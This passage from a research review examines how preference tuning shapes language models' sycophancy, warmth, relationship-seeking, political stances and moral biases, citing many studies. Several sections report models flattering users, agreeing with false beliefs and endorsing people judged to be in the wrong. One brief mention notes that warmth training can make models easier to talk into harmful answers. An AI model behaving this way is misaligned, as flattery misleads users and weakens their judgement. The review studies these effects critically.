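To find out what else had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, following written rubrics. Sycophancy meant agreeing too much, flattering without good reason and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a social peer rather than a tool, for instance by claiming to have had the same experience as the user. Specificity meant giving concrete content that fitted the person, and opinionatedness meant taking a clear position. GPT-5.4's scores for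 these traits barely varied when it graded the same 50 conversations three times, so it is a consistent grader, though people might still disagree with it about what counts as flattery.

The first two columns of figures below show the change in each trait from the generic and prompted models, taken together, to the two tuned models. The last column shows how many rating points, out of 100, went with each extra point of the trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

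| Trait | Change, all domains | Change, emotional domain | Rating points per trait point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +0.38 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +0.62 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.06 (not significant) |

Multiplying the change in each trait by that trait's link to ratings gives a rough idea of how much it mattered. Across all domains, specificity contributed about 2.2 rating points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. The tuned models' extra length, 297 characters per conversation, contributed another 1.9. Together these make up about 6 points of the tuned models' 6.9-point lead over the other two. By this estimate, specificity and length contributed more than twice as much as sycophancy and relationship-seeking.

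The calculation relies on correlations pooled over all four domains, and nobody varied the traits at random. Participants who enjoy a conversation may tell the model more about themselves and get more specific answers as a result, but rate it highly because they enjoyed it. The sycophancy was also mild. The personalised model had the highest average score, at only 3.09 out of 10.

Two minutes may have been too short to show how sycophancy develops. In conversations with at least three user messages, a more sycophantic reply from the model predicted a slightly more sycophantic message from the user, which in turn predicted more sycophancy from the model. Relationship-seeking showed the same pattern.

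### How a lead could reach a new subject

The emotional column in the table suggests why the tuned models still led on a subject missing from the PRISM data. All three rewarded traits also rose on emotional topics, and specificity and relationship-seeking rose about as much as they did overall. We would expect this if style carries over to new topics more easily than judgement does. The tuned models may have kept their lead by being detailed and friendly on emotional topics too, without having learned anything specific about distress.

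This is an inference, because Kirk and colleagues estimated the links between traits and ratings for all the domains together, and people who talked about their feelings may have rewarded different things. A direct test would be to instruct the generic model to write replies as long and as specific as the tuned model's, and measure how much of the tuned model's lead on emotional topics remained. If little remained, developers could get most of the benefit from a better prompt. The compiled prompts that beat DPO on therapy replies in Krishnan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this might work.

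If the explanation is right, the same habits would also appear in conversations where they do harm. For example, someone who has stopped taking their medication and feels wonderful may well prefer the model that congratulates them.

### When agreement does harm

A sycophantic reply can win a person's vote and still leave them less able to resolve their problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI model over eight turns. One version of the model endorsed the participant's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other disapproved of those actions.

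On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. If these people had supplied preference data, they would have taught a model to behave like the sycophantic version.

The experiment had no neutral version, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Nobody established who was at fault in these private quarrels either, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Two other experiments, with 1,605 people, avoid that second problem. Participants imagined themselves in disputes where users of a Reddit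 forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. Still, most of the results are stated intentions, recorded straight after the exchange. The closest measure of behaviour comes from letters that participants wrote to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical replies and 50% after the sycophantic ones.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from that forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. All 11 models are finished products, so the result doesn't show how much of this behaviour preference tuning caused.

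In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers varied tone separately from content. Half of the conditions used a warm, human-like style and the other half a neutral, machine-like one. Agreeing with people did harm in both styles, and tone made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

### Warmth that changes the content

Training a model to be warm can change the content of its replies as well as their tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewrites, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

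Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations for the extra errors. Training three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same responses did not consistently reduce accuracy, so the training procedure alone did not explain the errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge, so a developer who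 ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. Their result shows that a model can lose accuracy as it gains warmth, but not that the PRISM judgements had this effect, and PRISM-X's trait scores don't include accuracy. Prompting can also reduce accuracy. When they instructed three of the original models to be warm, errors often increased, though the increases were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning.

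Warm models may make more errors because of the examples they are trained on. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar for a different problem: warmth training can make models easier to talk into harmful answers. They rewrote users' messages to sound disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. In tests on four models, this made them less susceptible to such attacks. Ibrahim's team found no weakening of refusals on their own test, so the size of this safety problem probably depends on the training data and the attack.

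### After a month of conversations

People's liking for a friendly model also changes as they get used to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a separate study by the leader of PRISM-X, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very sociable, using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each participant to one version and to either emotional or political topics.

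In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

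By contrast, people who talked to the friendly versions showed more attachment. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. Yet their emotional health was no better. The difference between the groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small benefit or harm. For social health, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

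Emotional conversations similarly began as more engaging than political ones but lost that advantage over the month, and participants rated them as less helpful. At the end, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political group had improved while the emotional group had stayed the same, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to that comparison.

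A minority showed a more worrying pattern: they liked the model less over time but were sadder to leave it. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations are also emotional, the estimate is one extra person for every 11.

These results don't apply directly to PRISM-X's tuned models. The experiment compared versions that were more and less friendly than the model normally is, and participants liked moderate friendliness best and the most extreme version less. Tuning on PRISM only modestly increased relationship-seeking. But the experiment does show that people find a friendly model more engaging in a short first conversation, like those in PRISM-X, than they do a few weeks later. If the tuned models' lead came partly from friendliness, that part would probably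 shrink with use. Any part that came from useful detail might last, since the helpfulness ratings stayed steady.

### Tuning models for emotional support

Some researchers have tuned models specifically to comfort people, and their results depend heavily on how they decide which reply is better. An early difficulty was that supporters disagree. In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used about 17,000 replies to people seeking help, each labelled by two to four experts. A majority vote discards the minority's view, and with so few experts, one unusual verdict can distort the result. Wang and colleagues instead treat the labels as a small sample of what everybody would think, adjust them using patterns across all the replies, and then train the model to favour replies that most people would accept.

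The gains were small. Annotators imagined themselves as the help-seeker and rated 100 replies from each model on a five-point scale. Overall quality rose from 2.60 to 2.64, and the estimate of how widely people would find the reply helpful rose from 2.69 to 2.78. Training on majority votes left overall quality unchanged and made the suggestions slightly worse.

*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) pairs each doctor's reply with a soothing rewrite and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite. This teaches the model to sound kinder than a doctor, but gives it no examples in which the blunter reply was the right one.

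A model can also pick up habits that suit a human supporter better than a machine. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a DPO model that reduced the intensity of negative emotions more than most of the systems it was compared with. The model did especially well on informativeness, suggestions and sharing experiences, which the researchers attribute to reference replies in which supporters describe their own experiences. Such replies can be comforting and true from a person, but from a language model they are close to the claimed shared experience that PRISM-X's rubric counts as relationship-seeking and treats as a warning sign.

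More recent datasets try to separate how comforting a reply is from how competent it is. For *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), GPT-5-chat compared replies from the viewpoints of a client, a counsellor and an outside judge. A reply could win only if it was no worse on any measure and better on at least three, so a soothing answer with poor professional grounding should fail. However, one language model takes all three viewpoints and may miss the same problems in each. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead had three people judge each of 2,800 pairs of replies taken from the middle of real support conversations. The winning replies averaged 76 words and the losing ones 70, so a model could still learn that longer replies are slightly better.

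Another drawback of judging one reply at a time is that a question or a suggestion may prove useful only several turns later, as *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) points out. An annotator who sees just the next reply will tend to favour immediate reassurance over a question that would help later. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) partly addresses this by exploring many possible continuations of a conversation and building preference pairs from the supporter's choice of strategy. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) had three professional annotators rank complete dialogues. The annotators preferred systems that could combine several strategies in one message, but GPT-5 played the person in distress, so the rankings don't show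 how a real person would have felt.

### Telling help from flattery

There is a good case that the qualities people vote for often benefit them. Specificity was the trait most strongly linked to ratings in PRISM-X, and advice is usually better when it fits someone's circumstances. Extra length can also be useful. In the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, each additional 100 characters was associated with slightly fewer factual errors. In Cheng's experiment, warm wording without undue agreement did not measurably harm people's judgement. People in the month-long study felt a little better straight after talking to the friendlier models, although the effect faded. That brief benefit may be enough for someone who just wants ten minutes of company on a bad evening.

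Votes alone can't distinguish these cases from flattery, because both win votes. Asking different questions would help. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had people rate engagingness, likeability and helpfulness separately, and the relationship-seeking models scored higher only on the first two. If tuning raises liking but not helpfulness, the lead probably comes from charm. Repeating the ratings after several weeks would show whether the lead lasts.

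Some tests don't rely on the user's opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, asked factual questions in sad or anxious messages and counted the errors. Researchers can also describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each side, and check whether it tells both people they were right, in which case it is flattering at least one of them.

The most convincing evidence would be what people do afterwards, such as whether they apologise, make the appointment or speak to the friend they had been avoiding. Established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing can detect slower changes if researchers randomly assign people to a tuned or a prompted model and follow them for long enough. Clinicians can judge whether the advice was sound, which a distressed person may not be able to do. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*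 (2026) recruited both patients and clinicians for this kind of work. When patients and clinicians disagree about a reply, developers learn something that a single preference vote would not show.

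## Moral and political answers before and after tuning

The tuned models in PRISM-X kept their lead in controversial conversations, but the votes measure which answers people liked, not the positions in those answers on issues such as abortion or immigration. The tuned models could have kept their lead with the generic model's positions or with quite different ones. To find out whether tuning changes a model's positions, researchers have to measure them before and after each stage of training.

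### Reading a position from free text

An answer's stance is the position it takes on a debatable question. Researchers usually let a model write freely and then have a second language model classify the text. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) used a five-point scale. The two end points are for texts that mention only the good or only the bad side of an issue. The next two are for texts that mostly favour one side but briefly mention the other, and the midpoint is for neutral texts. Refusals have their own label.

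To make the test realistic, the researchers collected 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots and replaced the subject of each request with each of 212 political issues. This let them compare a model's blog posts, essays and poems about capitalism with the ones it wrote about AI regulation. Two people labelled 500 answers by hand and disagreed on only 14. The best classifier often confused answers that took only one side with answers that mostly took that side, but it almost never mistook support for opposition.

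A single answer is weak evidence of a model's stance, so the researchers looked for a default stance, which they defined as at least half of a model's answers to neutrally worded requests falling into the same category. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those it leaned clearly for or against. Some of these are subjects like domestic violence, where hardly anyone wants neutrality. But the model also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans. On 17 of the 20 issues with matching data from a voting website, all the models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters. The website's users are volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

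All eight models in IssueBench are finished assistants, so the results don't show which stage of training gave them these positions.

### Why forced-choice questionnaires can mislead

Giving the model a questionnaire would take much less work. The popular Political Compass Test asks whether people agree with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and has no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies using this test on language models had told the models to pick an option.

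Without an instruction forcing them to choose, three of the four GPT models tested gave no usable answer to any statement, and the most compliant model gave none to about a quarter of them. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63% argued for both sides. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model that normally gives a balanced answer look partisan.

Changing the question from how GPT-3.5 "perceives" a statement to "state your opinion" also moved it further across the political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the researchers asked for a short opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements. Even in free text, it contradicted itself on 13 statements when the wording changed.

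*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. The two models that Röttger and colleagues examined most closely stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under every wording. A questionnaire may therefore be adequate for finding a model's rough political direction, but it is a poor measure of how far tuning has moved the model, because rephrasing the questions can change its measured position just as much.

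### Tracking positions through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly measured models' stances while training them. They started with four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They took test questions from PRISM, removed the purely factual ones, sorted the rest into 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and kept 50 questions on each. At every checkpoint, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

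Let $v_s(T)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ over all the answers on topic $T$. The drift during a stage of training is

$$M_s(T) = v_s^{\text{after}}(T) - v_s^{\text{before}}(T)$$

For example, if neutral answers rise from 30% to 50%, the neutral drift is 0.20, and the other two stances must together lose 20 percentage points.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers early in training, and often by a lot. Bhatia and colleagues compared two datasets that developers use to teach general instruction following rather than politics: WildChat, which contains real conversations with OpenAI's models, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised neutral answers from the smallest Llama model by 38 points within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15. The researchers suggest that the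 model picked up GPT-3.5's cautious habits from WildChat. Choosing a dataset to make a model more useful may therefore also affect the position it takes on immigration.

Next, they continued training with preference pairs from UltraFeedback or Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. The table shows how training on UltraFeedback changed the small Llama model's answers after SFT on WildChat. Each cell gives the change in supportive, neutral and opposing answers, in percentage points.

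| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
| Climate change | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

SFT set the model's positions, and preference tuning made it somewhat more likely to take a side. Neutral answers became rarer in all nine cases, by 13 points on average. On immigration, preference tuning undid between a quarter and nearly half of the neutrality that SFT had added. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference tuning as minimal or no drift, which is fair for abortion under PPO but not for climate change, where support rose by 27 points.

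Pretraining can also contribute to a model's political lean, at least in tone. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the emotions in tweets written by 36 pretrained and tuned models with those in real tweets by American liberals and conservatives. On COVID-19, every model, including the pretrained ones, was closer to the liberals, so tuning can't be the only source of that lean. On abortion, the models had no consistent lean. When the prompt asked for a liberal or a conservative tweet, most tuned models changed their tone, but almost none of the pretrained ones did. Tuning therefore seems to make a model better at adopting a viewpoint on request, and so a stronger prompted baseline.

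### When both answers take the same side

Preference tuning can teach a model a position only if the two answers in a pair differ in position. Bhatia and colleagues call this difference the value gap and found that it was small in the standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers often differ in style or tone but not in position.

The linear reward described earlier shows why the gap matters. If each feature $k$ of an answer has a weight $\theta_k$, the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair changes with that weight at the rate

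$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_k} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta r)\big)\,\Delta\phi_k$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the winner's current lead in reward, and $\Delta\phi_k$ is how much more of the feature the winner has. If both answers support immigration equally strongly, $\Delta\phi_k$ is zero for that stance, and the pair doesn't change the stance's weight. In a real network, learning about style can still shift the stance. For example, if people prefer direct answers, a model may learn to hedge less about everything. This could be why neutral answers declined, but the experiment didn't test it.

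To test the effect of a large gap, the researchers had a bigger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts on the same 11 topics, one for and one against. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supportive answer was always preferred and one in which the opposing answer was. They then trained the small Llama model on each version and measured its answers about immigration.

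DPO raised support by 53 points when supportive answers were preferred in training. When opposing answers were preferred, the model moved towards opposition but did not adopt it as its main position. (The paper gives this shift as 0.46 and labels it "support", probably a slip for "oppose".) SimPO raised support by only 15 points when supportive answers were preferred. PPO changed support by at most 2 points in either case, and the researchers found that it moved the model further when the penalty for departing from the reference model was lighter.

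DPO's partial shift fits the formula for the ideal tuned model. Under that formula, given the same lead in reward over the alternatives, an answer that was rare before tuning ends up less likely than one that was common. A position that SFT has made rare is therefore harder to bring back.

The synthetic pairs covered the same topics as the test questions, so the experiment shows that preference data can change a model's positions on the topics it covers, but doesn't show whether the change spreads to others. Stance labels are also crude, because they don't distinguish someone who opposes immigration because of wages from someone who opposes it because of culture. Still, the results fit the earlier evidence that style carries over to new subjects more easily than judgement, and they suggest that ordinary preference pairs leave most of the positions a model learned in earlier training unchanged.

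### Moral dilemmas and the word "no"

Training a model for chat can also give it habits that nobody intended. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 on realistic dilemmas. The models usually favoured doing nothing, and this omission bias was stronger than people's. They chose to help others about half the time when helping required action, much as people did, but 99% of the time when it required no action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

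Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem and when asked whether you should stay on the call. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between such opposite wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

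Researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version had both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, had neither. So the biases probably come from chat training rather than from pretraining or further training in general. But the comparison covers only one model family, and it doesn't show whether SFT or preference tuning was responsible, because Meta's chat training included both.

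Maier argues that human ratings are not enough to detect such biases. An annotator who reads a thoughtful "no" to one wording of a question doesn't see the equally thoughtful "no" to the opposite wording. Annotators may prefer both answers to the alternatives, which trains the model to contradict itself.

Later work shows that the bias towards "no" is at least partly a matter of format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral choices. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, and varied the wording, the labels and the order of the options separately. Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ be how often a model endorses breaking a rule for the greater good when that answer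 is "yes", and $p_{\text{no}}$ how often it does so when the same answer is "no". Then

$$z = p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1, \qquad b = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$$

separate the stance $z$ from the pull of the format $b$. A model that endorses the choice 30% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second has a stance of 0.2, which is a slight lean in favour, and a bias of −0.6, which is a strong pull towards "no".

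Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91. About three quarters of it came from the word "no" and the rest from a tendency to choose the option printed last. With reasoning switched on, the bias shrank by 0.70. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed a simple test with reversed questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have failed it, although both had large biases.

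Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words. Two model judges agreed on 99.3% of these decisions and never recorded opposite ones, and the results matched the models' numerical ratings of each option well. This is good evidence that positions can be read from free text, although the dilemmas are well known and may have been in the models' training data. The study included no pretrained models, so the evidence that chat training causes the bias still comes from the Llama comparison.

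### Conflicts between a developer's own rules

Some positions may be unstable because the developer never decided what they should be. Companies guide automated training and human annotators with model specifications, which are documents that describe how their models should behave. The rules in these documents sometimes conflict. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and sent them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

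In one scenario, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices for the poor, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. A model judge scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores, which would be 2 if six models scored 5 and six scored 1, and zero if all twelve scored the same.

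At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 of the scenarios. In over 70,000, the split was much wider, with some models favouring a value that others opposed. The researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Cases in which all five broke a rule were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios with high disagreement. Often no answer could have satisfied every rule. Under one principle, for example, models should assume that users mean well, while the safety rules restrict information that a malicious user could misuse.

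Three model judges also disagreed about what counted as following the specification. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If human annotators differ as much in how they interpret the rules, their judgements will partly cancel out, and the model's answers will depend more on its earlier training.

The list of values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude models did most of the judging, so the test may miss conflicts that matter more for other models. Zhang and colleagues also note that pretraining and other differences between the models could explain part of the disagreement.

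### Tests of political even-handedness

Developers also test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, worded from liberal through neutral to conservative. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5 generally stayed neutral on balanced or slightly slanted prompts. Moderate bias appeared mainly on emotionally charged prompts, where the model gave personal opinions, covered only one side or amplified the user's rhetoric. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the difference seemed smaller than in earlier models. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports an overall reduction in bias of 30%.

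A test on contested subjects that used only calm, neutral questions would have missed most of the problem. The figures don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, however, because GPT-5 differs from its predecessors in many other ways.

Anthropic has published bias results for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. Its method, Paired Prompts, compares a model's replies to matching requests from opposing political sides. This can reveal bias that a single reply would not show, such as when a model writes a reasonable essay in favour of gun control but a shorter, weaker or heavily caveated one against it.

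*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses the same idea to train models as well as test them. Its pairs include Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model must argue both for and against each member of a pair. The paper measures sentiment consistency, which compares the rhetoric and framing of the replies, and helpfulness consistency, which compares how much direct, substantive help they give. Separating the two is useful because a model can write equally long essays about both presidents but sound admiring in one and grudging in the other.

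Consistency has weaknesses as a goal. Somebody has to decide which subjects are equivalent, and people on both sides may object to the choice. A model could also be consistent by being equally unhelpful to everyone. To show that the training works on unfamiliar subjects, researchers need to test the model on pairs of subjects and kinds of request that were not in the training data, because it may have learned only to treat particular pairs, such as Obama and Reagan, alike.

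### Political answers after training on sports teams

A model's political positions can also shift when the training data contains no politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each on fewer than 100 examples that asked for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal American states and the other teams from the South. The study used supervised fine-tuning on stated preferences rather than preference tuning on compared answers.

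Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Instead, their answers to nine political questions, on a scale from 0 to 9, changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. Both rated the right to bear arms and abortion higher than the original model did. Their ratings of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, often dropped to 0, compared with 5 for the original. Both occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, although the original almost always rated it at 9.

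The simplest explanation for the change in answers is that the models learned to give opinions. The original model usually denies having any, and every training example rewarded a blunt personal choice. Training may also have damaged the models. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a human right. The coastal model explained one answer about abortion with a sentence about taco ingredients. Because the test allowed only a single number, some of the apparent change in belief may be noise.

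A third copy trained to name favourite colours would have helped to separate these explanations. If its political answers had moved in the same way, the cause would not have been sport or geography. Even without that test, the experiment gives reason to be wary of predicting political side effects from what the training data seems to imply.

### Which stage makes a model persuasive

A model's positions matter more if it can change people's minds. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested how much each stage of training adds to this ability. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that a developer had altered to refuse less often, and trained it in three steps:

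1. SFT on text from conspiracy websites, which the researchers needed because the model still refused to write persuasively.
2. SFT on persuasive arguments.
3. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, on pairs of arguments for the same claim. The winner was the argument that had changed readers' minds more.

They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. Each person read texts on ten issues, including banning fossil fuels and enlarging the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement before and after each text. All the models received the participant's profile and adapted their texts to it.

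| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy SFT | 0.103 |
| Conspiracy SFT, then persuasive SFT | 0.178 |
| Both kinds of SFT, then IPO | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive SFT increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations, and IPO added only 0.03, which is not significant. IPO could still have an effect, because the 95% interval for its contribution, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −0.05 to 0.06 on the agreement scale. At the upper end, IPO would have added more than three quarters as much as persuasive SFT did. The pairs used for IPO also came from the same collection of arguments as the SFT data, so they may have added little new information.

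Opinions moved most on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico, and hardly at all on whether social networks make people stupid. Dalmiere and colleagues suspect that people have firmer views on things they encounter every day. The experiment measured opinions immediately after reading. Its training pairs rewarded persuasion rather than popularity, so it doesn't show whether tuning on ordinary votes makes a model more persuasive.

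A model can also change people's opinions without anyone training or prompting it to. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes a 2026 study by Yale researchers in which the framing of chatbots' accurate answers about history modestly shifted people's opinions.

### How a slanted answer can win the vote

When two political answers lean the same way, choosing between them cannot remove the slant, and a person who picks the clearer or more detailed one may not notice it. This is likely to happen often, because the eight models in IssueBench took almost identical stances on most issues, with an average divergence of 0.02 or less between any two models on a scale from 0 to 1.

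When answers differ in slant, the result depends on who votes. Suppose 70% of people would choose an answer slanted towards their own side over a balanced one, and 20% would choose an answer slanted towards the other side over a balanced one. In a group split equally between left and right, a left-leaning answer gets 45% of votes against the balanced one and loses. If four fifths of the group are on the left, the same answer gets 60% and wins. Tuning on that group's pooled votes would favour the slanted answer, and the tuned model would seem better in any test with similar judges.

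Personalised tuning could remove the advantage of balanced answers even in an evenly divided population. A model could win 70% of votes on the left and 70% on the right by giving each side the slant it likes. The consensus systems had a safeguard against this because everyone in a group judged the same statement.

These percentages are invented, and real partisans may be more tolerant of balance, since many people ask political questions to understand the other side. But balance goes against the request when a user asks for only one side. In IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues requested texts about the good side of an issue, and GPT-4o-mini consistently added some of the bad side on 77 of the 212 issues. When they asked for criticism, it consistently added some of the good side on 86. Someone who wants a campaign speech may well vote for a model that leaves the caveats out, though IssueBench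 didn't collect votes.

In PRISM-X, how firmly a model took a position had no significant link with people's ratings, which is some evidence that a model doesn't have to take sides to be popular. But the trait score measured how clear the position was, not whether the participant shared it. Some people may have rated a model higher because it agreed with them and others lower because it didn't, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

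## Judges, simulated users and the design of a sound test

Recruiting hundreds of people to talk to several models is slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with model judges, or with simulated users that both hold the conversations and judge them. Either method can correctly identify the model people like best overall but miss how its lead varies by subject.

### A simulated twin for each participant

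Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in place of the participants. They gave it each person's demographic details, self-described values and instructions from 2023 for how an AI should behave, and told it to play that person. In the easier version, GPT-4o read the four conversations the real participant had held and ranked the models. In the harder version, it received only the participant's instruction for the conversation, such as to talk about emotional wellbeing, then held its own conversations with all four models and ranked them.

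The table compares both versions with the human rankings. The last column shows how well people's rankings matched their own ratings in the same trial. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Measure | GPT-4o ranks the human conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations | People's self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
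| Correlation of the four models' worths | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Same favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Kendall's τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o ranked the four models in the correct overall order in its own conversations, and swapped only the top two when it read the human ones. But each correlation is calculated from only four numbers, and errors about individuals can cancel out over 1,855 trials.

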